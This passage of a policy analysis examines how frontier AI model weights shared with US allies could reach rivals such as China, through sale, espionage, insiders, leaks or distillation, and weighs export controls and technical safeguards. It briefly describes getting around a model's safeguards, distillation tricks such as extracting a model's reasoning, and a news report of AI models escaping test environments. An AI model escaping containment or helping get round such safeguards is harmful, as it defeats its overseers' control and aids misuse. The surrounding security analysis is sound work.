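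This is strong evidence that the rockets went from Romania to the US Army, then to the Syrian group, and finally to the Islamic State. The United States did not reply to the investigators' questions. It had also supplied Eastern European weapons to Iraqi forces, so the Islamic State could have captured some of the other items from them. Conflict Armament Research considers this less likely because its investigators had not seen similar weapons in Iraqi stocks and the time between export and recovery was so short. An anti-tank guided missile made in the European Union reached the Islamic State within two months of leaving the factory, after being held by the United States and then by a party to the Syrian war.

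The European governments concerned told Conflict Armament Research that they considered the weapons diverted if the United States had agreed not to retransfer them. Bulgaria's sales to Saudi Arabia all included a ban on retransfer. However, some weapons went to the United States under international import certificates, which contain no such ban, so the United States did not break a promise by sending them to Syria.

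The Islamic State looted most of its weapons from the Iraqi and Syrian armies, as Reuters reported in *Arms supplied by U.S., Saudi ended up with Islamic State, researchers say* (2017). These transfers mattered more for certain weapons, especially rockets that could penetrate modern tank armor. Nothing in the evidence suggests that Washington wanted the Islamic State to have them. It armed groups fighting in Syria, including some that were fighting the Islamic State, and then could not control what happened to the weapons.

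The rockets contained no great technological secrets, so the case is a poor guide to how carefully the United States would protect an ally's advanced designs. But it shows that a powerful democracy with an elaborate export-control system may break a retransfer promise when it has a strong enough reason. The incentives resemble Israel's in the sale to China. The United States had a pressing goal in Syria, and the risk to Romania and Bulgaria seemed small or distant.

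Romania and Bulgaria rely on the United States for their defense through NATO, so neither was likely to impose a serious penalty on it. They could refuse further export licenses, but they would lose sales and annoy their main protector. The United States, by contrast, could make Israel cancel a contract because Israel depended on it.

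## What the cases imply for model weights

The concern about AI is that the weights of an advanced American model could reach a rival such as China through an ally. The ally would first have to obtain the weights, then sell them, trade them, or lose them to a spy or an insider, and China would have to be able to run the model. There is no public case of all three steps happening with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so the concern depends on how closely weights resemble the technologies that did reach third countries through allies.

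### How an ally could obtain the weights

The simplest way for an ally to obtain model weights is by agreement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. The weights could stay in one place while people in the allied countries used the model over the internet. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations, and he accepts that someone would have to monitor the licensees to stop them from copying the weights or passing them on. This would be harder than monitoring uranium, because an inspector can detect missing nuclear fuel by weighing what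 remains, but a copied file leaves the original unchanged.

An American company can also put weights in a data center abroad without giving them to the host country. Companies have good reason to do this, since a model responds faster when the servers are near its users. But *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights, points out that serving a model tends to spread its weights across rented chips and shared data centers.

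Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that foreign intelligence services or insiders could steal weights from an overseas data center. The host government, even in a close ally, may also have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings, which has funding for this work from Google's philanthropic arm, does not conclude that foreign hosting is necessarily unacceptable. The danger depends on who runs the data center, what work it does and how closely the host's goals match those of the United States. For example, a thief would gain much less from a site that stores only last year's model than from one where a company is training its next. Brookings also considers physical attacks, such as the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026.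 Such strikes can put a model out of service but do not give the attacker a copy.

The ally could also steal the weights. Jonathan Pollard's case shows that a friendly government will accept stolen American secrets if they are useful enough. An ally that can rent a model over the internet has little reason to steal it, but Washington can cut off that access. In June 2026 an American export order led the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic restored international access to one of the models on July 1, but the episode gave allies more reason to want their own copies.

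### How the weights could move on

The historical record only weakly supports the idea that an ally would deliberately sell American weights to a rival. There is proof that Israel sold Israeli weapons to China, such as the Harpy and the Python-3, but not that those weapons contained American technology. The closest parallel is therefore a derived product, such as an American model that an allied company fine-tunes (trains further) on its own military data. The resulting model would contain most of what the American developer had paid for, but also some real work by the ally. The ally could then claim the model as its own, as Israeli officials did with products based on American designs.

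The price of model weights could tempt a holder to sell them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Elta had to build a new radar for every aircraft it wanted to sell, while a seller of weights can make another copy for almost nothing. But the buyer can make copies too, so the seller cannot expect a second order for the same model.

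There is stronger evidence that allies lose secrets to spies, as Britain did with Klaus Fuchs. China also appears to be looking for AI secrets in allied countries. In September 2026 Britain's MI5 said that a China-linked institution had funded academic research on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). More than 100 researchers may have helped without knowing it. MI5's allegation concerns research findings rather than weights, but Chinese intelligence would presumably also be interested in the weights of an American model if a British agency held them.

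Insiders are a danger even at companies that take secrecy seriously. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a few people in a private online chat group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, on the day the company announced it. Anthropic had described the model as too dangerous to release. One member of the group was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. They could use the model, but there is no report that they took the weights. The case did not involve an ally, but an ally that held weights would have its own contractors, and the developer would probably have little say in choosing them.

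### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft of frontier weights appears to have come to light by early December 2026. The known incidents involved other things. For example, American authorities arrested a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, in 2024 and accused him of taking confidential documents about the company's AI and supercomputing infrastructure. Such documents could help a rival build a data center but would not give it a working model.

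Weights have leaked from people who held them lawfully, though. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within two weeks someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of a Mistral model. Neither model was among the most capable of its day, and neither leak was aimed at a particular country. But both leaks happened after the developer had shared the weights, so they are the closest precedents for onward diversion of a model.

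The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Developers may not have to announce one. When KQED covered AI models that had escaped from their test environments in July 2026, it noted that no law in force required public disclosure of such incidents, although California law requires it for data breaches. A company might also not know that it had lost anything. Fuchs began passing on secrets in 1941, and the codebreakers did not identify him until the end of the decade.

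Chinese companies were still going to great trouble in 2026 to copy American models through fake accounts. They would have had less need to do so if they had the weights, which is one modest reason to doubt that China had already secretly obtained the best American ones. Chinese intelligence could still have stolen them without sharing them with commercial developers.

### Copying, tracing and disguising a model

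The first aircraft for the Phalcon project stayed in Israel for many months while American officials argued against the sale. Model weights can be moved much faster. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Sending them over a network at 100 megabits per second would take about 62 hours.

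The size of the file is an obstacle for a hacker because security staff may notice such a large transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) makes this point, although, as its title indicates, a thief can reduce the problem by compressing the weights. A government that holds the file lawfully can pass it on without this difficulty. The speed of copying therefore raises the risk of a sale in particular, since Washington might have no time to object.

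Weights are also harder to trace than most hardware. Investigators used lot numbers on the Islamic State's rockets to trace them to a delivery to the US Army. A copied file has no such identifier unless somebody adds one. Developers can put a slightly different pattern into the weights each recipient gets, or train the model to give an unusual response to a particular question. If every ally had its own marked copy, a leaked file could show whose copy it was, which would be better evidence than there is for the American thermal sights that reached China. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, making such marks survive changes to the model is an unsolved problem.

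The supplier would also need to examine the rival's copy. The Harpies reportedly appeared at a military exercise, where foreign observers could see them, and investigators can recover a missile from a battlefield and study it in a laboratory. But the Chinese military could run a stolen model in a closed data center for years without outsiders seeing it. If a company sold access to the model instead, investigators could at least query it.

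A rival could also disguise the model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an investigator with both files could still compare them. Distillation makes this much harder because the new model can have a different architecture and may share none of the original's weights. Only its behavior would be similar. Researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model descends from another, but similar behavior can have several explanations. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and Chinese companies distill American models through ordinary internet access. A Chinese company with stolen weights could attribute any resemblance to that kind of distillation. As with the Lavi and the J-10, investigators might see a likeness but be unable to prove its origin.

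### Servicing, computing power and age

China had to send parts of its Harpy drones back to Israel, which gave Washington a second chance to intervene. Model weights do not wear out or need spare parts. A buyer does need software to run them, but China has many engineers who could write it. Diversion of weights is therefore a greater risk, because a supplier that fails to stop the first transfer may have no later chance to limit the damage.

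The weights would not give China all of their developer's knowledge, however. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) explains that a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, while the techniques for building better models are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Access to weights can reveal some of these techniques. But a rival with only the weights would have a copy of one model and might not be able to train the next. It might have to steal again, or keep a spy in place to supply each new version.

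Running the model takes a lot of computing power, which lowers the risk somewhat. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 20 of them just to hold a model the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, and more to serve many users. That could be a serious problem for a poor country under sanctions, but not for China. If prosecutors are right about the Supermicro servers, one smuggling scheme delivered roughly 10,000 advanced chips in a few weeks, enough to run several hundred copies. A shortage of chips would still limit China's use of the model. China might be able to equip its intelligence agencies but not offer the model to hundreds of millions of people.

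The most important difference may be how quickly models age. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, matching a model after two years would take an eighth of the original computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million to replicate in 2026. By contrast, China's own early-warning radar was still worth having when it entered service, reportedly in 2007, seven years after Israel cancelled the Phalcon.

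A transfer through an ally is also likely to take longer than a direct theft, because the ally has to obtain the weights first. If the weights reach China a year and a half after the model's release, Chinese developers may already have a model that is as good. Rapid aging therefore lowers the risk considerably, but less so when an ally regularly receives the newest model. Rapid aging also offers little protection if the model has a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, because a rival could do a lot of harm with that ability in a few months.

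### A worked example with invented figures

The figures here are invented to show how the risks combine. Suppose an ally holds a model's weights for a year, about as long as the model remains at the frontier. In that year there is a 2 percent chance that the ally's government sells or trades the weights to a rival, a 5 percent chance that it loses them through penetration, and a 3 percent chance that an insider passes them on for his own reasons.

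If these events are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely, the chance that all three fail to happen is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 90.3 percent. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 9.7 percent.

This is slightly less than 10 percent, the sum of the three figures, because two leaks could occur in the same year. With three such allies, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is 1 − 0.903³, or about 26 percent.

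The rival could also get the weights directly from the American developer. If the chance of this is 20 percent, adding one ally raises the total to 1 − 0.80 × 0.903, or about 27.8 percent. The ally adds 7.8 percentage points rather than the full 9.7 because in some cases the rival would have obtained the weights from the developer anyway. Three allies would add about 21 points.

The result depends heavily on the developer's own security. If the rival had a 60 percent chance of getting the weights directly from the developer, one ally would add only 3.9 percentage points to its overall chance. Careful control over allies is therefore most valuable when the developer already protects its weights well.

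The calculation assumes that the ally already has the weights, as it would under a sharing agreement. If the ally first had to steal them and had a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the added risk would be only about 0.8 percentage points on top of the original 20 percent. A generous sharing agreement with a trustworthy ally could therefore add more risk than the chance that a less trustworthy one steals the weights.

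Leaks from different allies may not be independent. Three allies might run the model on the same kind of server, with the same undiscovered flaw, so hackers who could break into one could break into all three. In the extreme case where all three leak together or not at all, the combined chance of a leak is 9.7 percent instead of 26. If the developer's data center has the same flaw, the allies add even less risk, since the hackers could go there directly. But one leak can also raise the risk of another. If Washington forgives one ally for selling the weights of one model, another ally may decide that it can safely sell the next.

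Each holder's chance of losing the weights may also change as the number of holders grows. A rival has a limited number of skilled hackers and recruiters, so three targets might each face less effort than one would. But the rival could also concentrate on the ally with the weakest security, and it is more likely to find an easy target when more allies hold the weights.

### Would the thief want to share?

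A government that steals the weights of a frontier model has an advantage over every country without them. Selling a copy would reduce that advantage and might reveal the theft, so deliberate sales of stolen weights would probably be rare. The invented figure of 2 percent may be too high for such sales.

However, a government that steals a model mainly wants to keep it from its own enemies. A government in the Middle East or Europe might not mind much if China had the same model, especially if China offered something valuable in return. Pakistan's centrifuges show that stolen technology does not always stay with the country that stole it, whether or not the government approved all of Khan's exports. Wanting exclusivity also does not stop a spy or a greedy employee. Officials may even have a reason to hide a leak, because they could not warn the Americans without admitting the original theft.

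### A rival's other options

China does not need an ally to benefit from American models. It can distill them, download the open-weight models that some developers publish, or try to steal weights directly from American companies.

Distillation is the best-documented alternative. Besides training on an American model's answers, a developer can trick the model into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, have it remove errors from training data, or have it grade the new model's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. American companies' spending on protecting their weights does not prevent this.

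According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through networks of fake accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts. One researcher estimates that these exchanges produced between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. DeepSeek reportedly used about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train its R1 model. A third of the estimated total would be roughly 8 to 21 times that amount, which is large but less than CNAS suggests when it concludes that even a single company's share would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that can follow new releases so quickly has less need for an old set of weights from an ally.

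American security agencies go further. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of using the technique and describe it as the core of their development strategy. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some details need caution. For example, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The general accusation is more credible than the dates, because several American companies have separately described distillation campaigns.

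Nobody outside the Chinese companies can tell how much distillation has improved their models. To measure this, a researcher would need the companies' private training data and would have to train the same model twice, with and without the data from American models. CNAS infers from the companies' effort that distillation must be worthwhile. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show that distillation gives them everything the original model can do.

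Open-weight models are another substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cited researchers who said Chinese open models were closing the gap with the United States. China therefore gains less from stolen weights than the Soviet Union gained from atomic bomb secrets, which had no public substitute.

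But the gap may be much wider for particular abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks. One test asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choice, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Another test simulated a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

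The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the same results. Someone who stole the weights would, because they could remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer watching. For a rival interested in hacking, that is a large advantage over distilling the model through an account that the developer can monitor and close. These figures are from July 2026, and the gap may have changed since.

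Because a rival could also steal the weights directly, an ally adds less to the danger, but it still adds some, as the worked example shows. A rival's reliance on any one method is also easy to overstate. The Soviet Union had several sources in the atomic project and could compare their reports. China could likewise use distillation to improve a stolen model or to reproduce some abilities of a newer one it failed to steal.

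### Whether an ally would guard the weights better

An allied government might protect weights better than an AI company does. It can vet employees more intrusively, put guards around a building and use secret intelligence about foreign hackers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that AI companies face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle alone. Their claim is plausible, though several of them work for or co-founded security businesses that could profit from stronger protection. Belfield wrote in 2024 that companies had not yet reached a level of security that would probably stop organized criminals or insiders, let alone a capable state.

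Belfield ranks an allied project as more secure than a company's but less secure than one run by the United States alone. His plan would keep the main computers on American soil, with American agencies in charge of security. The ranking is a judgment about how well such a project could work, not a measurement. It also depends on the ally using government-level security. If the ally passes the weights to a local company to serve its customers, that company may protect them no more carefully than an American one would.

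Sharing the weights usually adds a copy. If the developer sends a copy to an ally and keeps its own, a rival can choose between two places to attack, and even if the ally's security is better, it does not protect the original. The risk could fall if the developer instead moved its only copy from a poorly protected office to an ally's military facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favors keeping weights in a small number of locations, but because this would make it easier to monitor what people do with a model. Even with few locations, security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

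Sharing could still reduce the total risk if the ally gave something in return, such as warnings about hackers or expertise that helped the developer protect its own copy. British scientists contributed a good deal to the atomic project that Fuchs betrayed. An ally with an authorized copy also has less reason to steal one, and it has promised to protect what it received.

### What the historical cases cannot measure

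Israel's sales to China, Fuchs's spying and Khan's exports are well known because something went wrong, or at least was suspected to have gone wrong. A radar that an ally bought, used for 30 years and scrapped is rarely written about. The well-known cases can therefore show that a route exists and how it worked, but not whether one shared technology in five reaches a rival or one in five thousand.

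To estimate the real chances of diversion, researchers would need a list of all the sensitive technologies the United States shared with its allies over some period, compiled without regard to what happened to them. They would then have to find out how many reached a rival. GAO's count of potential violations leaves out leaks that officials never discovered, so it can't replace such a list. Even a complete list would consist mostly of aircraft, missiles and electronics, so researchers would still have to decide how much to adjust the result for model weights, which an employee can carry out of the building on a hard drive.

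## Export rules and safeguards for weights held abroad

In January 2025, the United States introduced its first export controls on model weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was based partly on the worry that weights could leak through a friendly country. According to its preamble, some risk of diversion remains even when the destination is "a U.S. ally with a robust export control system". The Bureau's evidence of actual diversion concerned chips, which Chinese companies had bought through foreign subsidiaries. For weights, it argued that anyone who obtained one copy could send more anywhere in the world, so a single leak might be permanent.

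### Which weights, and where they could go

The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take almost five months to do that many. The Bureau used the number of operations as a rough measure of a model's ability. Developers know this number because they set a computing budget before training starts.

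Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. Some older closed models could therefore have become exempt whenever someone published a better model. That makes sense given how quickly models age. But because the rule compared models by their average results on common benchmarks, a closed model could have become exempt while it was still much better at hacking than any published one.

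Exporting controlled weights to any country required a license. The main exception was for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could hold the weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau, China or other countries under American arms embargoes, if the data center was secure enough. The Bureau would normally refuse licenses for everyone else. Israel and the United Arab Emirates were not on the list. An American company could have kept weights in its own data center in Tel Aviv, but an Israeli company would have needed a license it was unlikely to get. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* pointed out that the list also split the European Union's internal market, because it left out some member states.

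AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the legal text, lists the security requirements. The data center had to meet the standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The weights had to be on machines that no other organization used. The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and had to look more closely at people who had worked for Chinese companies.

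The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that might expose the weights. If a connection was fast enough to transfer the whole model out within six months, users could reach it only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a model the size of Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, the threshold is about 180 kilobytes per second. A chatbot serving a thousand people at once could easily send that much text, so the limit would have affected ordinary services.

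These measures targeted spies and insiders, the routes with the strongest historical evidence. But permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries, whatever their nationality, could work with the weights without an individual license, so the rule depended heavily on the company's vetting. Klaus Fuchs's case suggests that this opening was significant.

### Copies, fine-tuned models and foreign weights

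A company that received controlled weights could not freely pass them on. A French company could have sent an American model to a German company with a secure data center, but would have needed a license to send it to an Emirati one. Like American rules on other commercial goods, the restriction still applied after the weights left the United States, so it did not depend on any promise from the French government.

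The rule also covered modified versions of a controlled model, such as fine-tuned or compressed ones, so an ally could not have claimed them as its own, as Israel did with some weapons.

The rule also reached models that foreign companies had trained themselves on advanced chips covered by American export rules. A French company that had trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips, for example, would have needed American permission to sell the weights to a Saudi company, even though the file contained nothing made in America. This was a broader claim than Washington's over the Kfir fighter, which had an American engine.

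Distilled models would have been harder to control. The rule counted the operations used to train a model, including fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare the training data, so a company could have generated millions of answers with a controlled model and used them to train a smaller one that fell below the threshold.

### In force but not enforced

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Woodward and Rogoyski, among others, accordingly describe the rule as rescinded, as does Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

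GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not completed the formal steps to repeal it. The department's own wording may have caused some of the confusion about the rule's status, since one version of its press release said that it had "announced" a rescission and another that it had "initiated" one. GAO also decided that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

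The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to replace at least part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as rescinding portions of the AI Diffusion Rule and creating a more streamlined framework. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes a draft withdrawn the same day, probably the same one, that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. If so, the replacement might have been stricter than "streamlined" suggests.

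In July 2026 the law firm Covington reported that the department had still neither rescinded nor replaced the rule. The Bureau was relying on part of the rule's text to require chip licenses for some buyers in the Emirates. The controls on weights were therefore still law then, but a company that ignored them faced little risk of enforcement. A future administration could presumably start enforcing them again without writing a new rule.

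### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the government restricted two American models through a letter to one company. On June 9, Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use for hacking.

In a letter on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone.

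The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute is a reason to suspect a political motive, but Anthropic itself had said Mythos was dangerous.

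On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos for a group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department ended the whole order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. International users regained access to Fable the next day, with tighter safeguards.

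Lutnick's stated worry was that foreign intelligence officers would use a model running on Anthropic's servers, which is a different kind of diversion from an ally receiving weights and passing them on. A worldwide ban on foreigners also fit neither of the government's concerns well. It covered Canadian and British users as well as Chinese ones, and if Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal who knew how to get around the safeguards would have kept access.

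### Whether an answer is an export

The order had two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other was a regulation that lets the Bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown considers the regulation's use against every foreign person unprecedented.

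The main objection is that a person who asks a model a question does not receive it. The user sends text to a server and gets text back, without seeing the weights or source code. The Bureau said in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release.

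Commerce could respond that users can distill a model, so enough access amounts to taking part of it. This concern is reasonable, given how many exchanges Chinese companies have had with American models. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs. That is also possible with enough work, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that particular answers from a model could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item, but the June order did not identify any such answers or items.

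On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress on June 30, 2026, would give the Bureau explicit power over remote access to items under its regulations. Mayer Brown points out that Congress would have little reason to consider the bill if the Bureau already had this power. The bill would clearly matter for advanced chips, including those that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia. Its effect on AI services is less certain, because lawyers would still have to settle whether a running model is an item under the regulations.

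Controls on weights have a firmer legal basis, since anyone who receives the weights has the technology itself, but they are much harder to enforce after export. Anthropic cut off foreign users by switching off its own service. If an allied defense ministry had held a copy of Mythos, Lutnick's letter would have had no effect unless the ministry chose to obey it.

### Keeping weights in the supplier's hands

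The simplest safeguard is to keep the weights in the United States and let allies use the model over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule encouraged this by placing no new limits on such access. An ally that does not hold the weights cannot sell them or lose them to spies in its defense ministry, but a rival could still steal them from the developer or distill the model through accounts registered in the ally's country. The safeguard also requires that allied staff have no access to the weights in the United States, as Fuchs's case shows.

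Under this arrangement, the ally depends on a foreign company. Its officials have to send their questions, some of them sensitive, to the company's servers, and they lose the model if Washington orders the company to stop. A ministry could keep its most secret work off the service, but that might be the work where the model would be most useful.

An American company can give faster service by running a data center on the ally's territory. The ally has no authorized copy of the weights, so it would have to seize or steal one before it could deliberately sell it. The weights are still at risk from local employees, foreign hackers, physical attack, and the host country's legal powers. The AI Diffusion Rule's security standards addressed some of these risks, but the government never enforced them, so there is no record of how well they would have worked. Inspections would also be less useful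 than they are for chips, because the operator would have to find a theft of weights in its network records.

Washington can cut off the service even if the servers are in the ally's country. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses using the models through major cloud platforms lost access in June at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic, not to the platforms.

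### Weights the ally can run but not read

Encryption might let an ally run a model on its own servers without being able to copy it in usable form. The supplier would send the weights encrypted, and a protected part of the processor would decrypt them only while using them. Before the supplier released the key, the processor would have to prove that it was running approved software. The ally would see the model's answers but not the readable weights, and a spy who stole the file would get only the encrypted version.

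Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organizations to rank priorities for AI security. Confidential computing, which protects weights and other components in this way, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. The rankings show that experts think the approach is worth pursuing, but are not evidence that it would withstand an attack by a government.

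An ally's own government would be an especially difficult attacker to stop. It could spend months taking the hardware apart in a laboratory, whereas a thief in an American data center might have only minutes. If it extracted the weights, it could sell them or train them further. Encryption would also not prevent distillation, because the ally would still receive the model's answers.

No arrangement for the keys needed to run the model can give the ally complete independence and also leave the supplier in complete control. If the processor needs a new key from the supplier every week, a stolen server soon becomes useless, but Washington can disable the ally's model by withholding the next key. A permanent key would guarantee the ally's access but remove the supplier's last technical means of stopping a retransfer.

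### Promises between governments

If the ally receives readable weights, the supplier has to rely largely on the ally's promises. The ally could agree not to pass on the weights or anything trained from them, to protect them to an agreed standard, and to report leaks. These promises mainly address deliberate sales, and they can also prevent disputes over derived products. They cannot stop a spy, although the ally would have to explain any security lapse.

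Governments have a mixed record of keeping such promises. Israel seems to have kept to the 2005 understanding on China, but it signed under sanctions and depends on Washington more than many allies do. The United States apparently broke its own promises about the European weapons it sent to Syria. Breaches involving weights would also be harder to investigate than those involving arms, because there is no physical weapon to look for.

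Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country outside the favored group could have doubled its standard chip allocation by giving the United States security assurances. The rule had no equivalent for weights. Israel could therefore have received more chips by promising to protect American technology, but its companies would probably still have been refused if they asked for a frontier model.

An agreement could bind the supplier as well. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. The United States could, for example, promise not to cut off an ally's hospitals or cyber defenders without notice. The United States would give up some freedom to act in an emergency, but the ally would have less reason to demand its own copy of the weights or to steal one.

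### Why revocable access worries allies

Woodward and Rogoyski, academics at the University of Surrey, argue that the June order gave every country without a frontier developer a reason to want its own AI. Some European leaders have similar concerns. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that Washington might switch off overnight.

The two academics compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterward it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China also built or revived their own systems, and the three programs together cost tens of billions of dollars.

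The comparison with satellite navigation explains why countries want their own frontier models better than it predicts whether they will succeed. A navigation system can be useful without beating GPS, but a country that wants a frontier model has to keep up with developers who spend more every year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and note that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Even national AI projects often depend on American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that most countries run open-weight or licensed models on domestic servers instead of trying to train frontier models. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

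Open-weight models are attractive to allies as protection against losing access to American models, and many of the best ones are Chinese. If Washington cuts off its allies often enough, it may push them toward Chinese models, even though it was trying to keep American technology away from China. Fewer American weights would then be held abroad, where they could leak, but the United States would also have less influence over how its allies use AI.

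The few allies that can afford to train their own advanced models could sell the weights without breaking any promise about American technology, just as Israel tried to sell the Phalcon. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the United States some control over the largest of these models if their developers had used chips covered by American rules, but the Commerce Department has stopped enforcing it.
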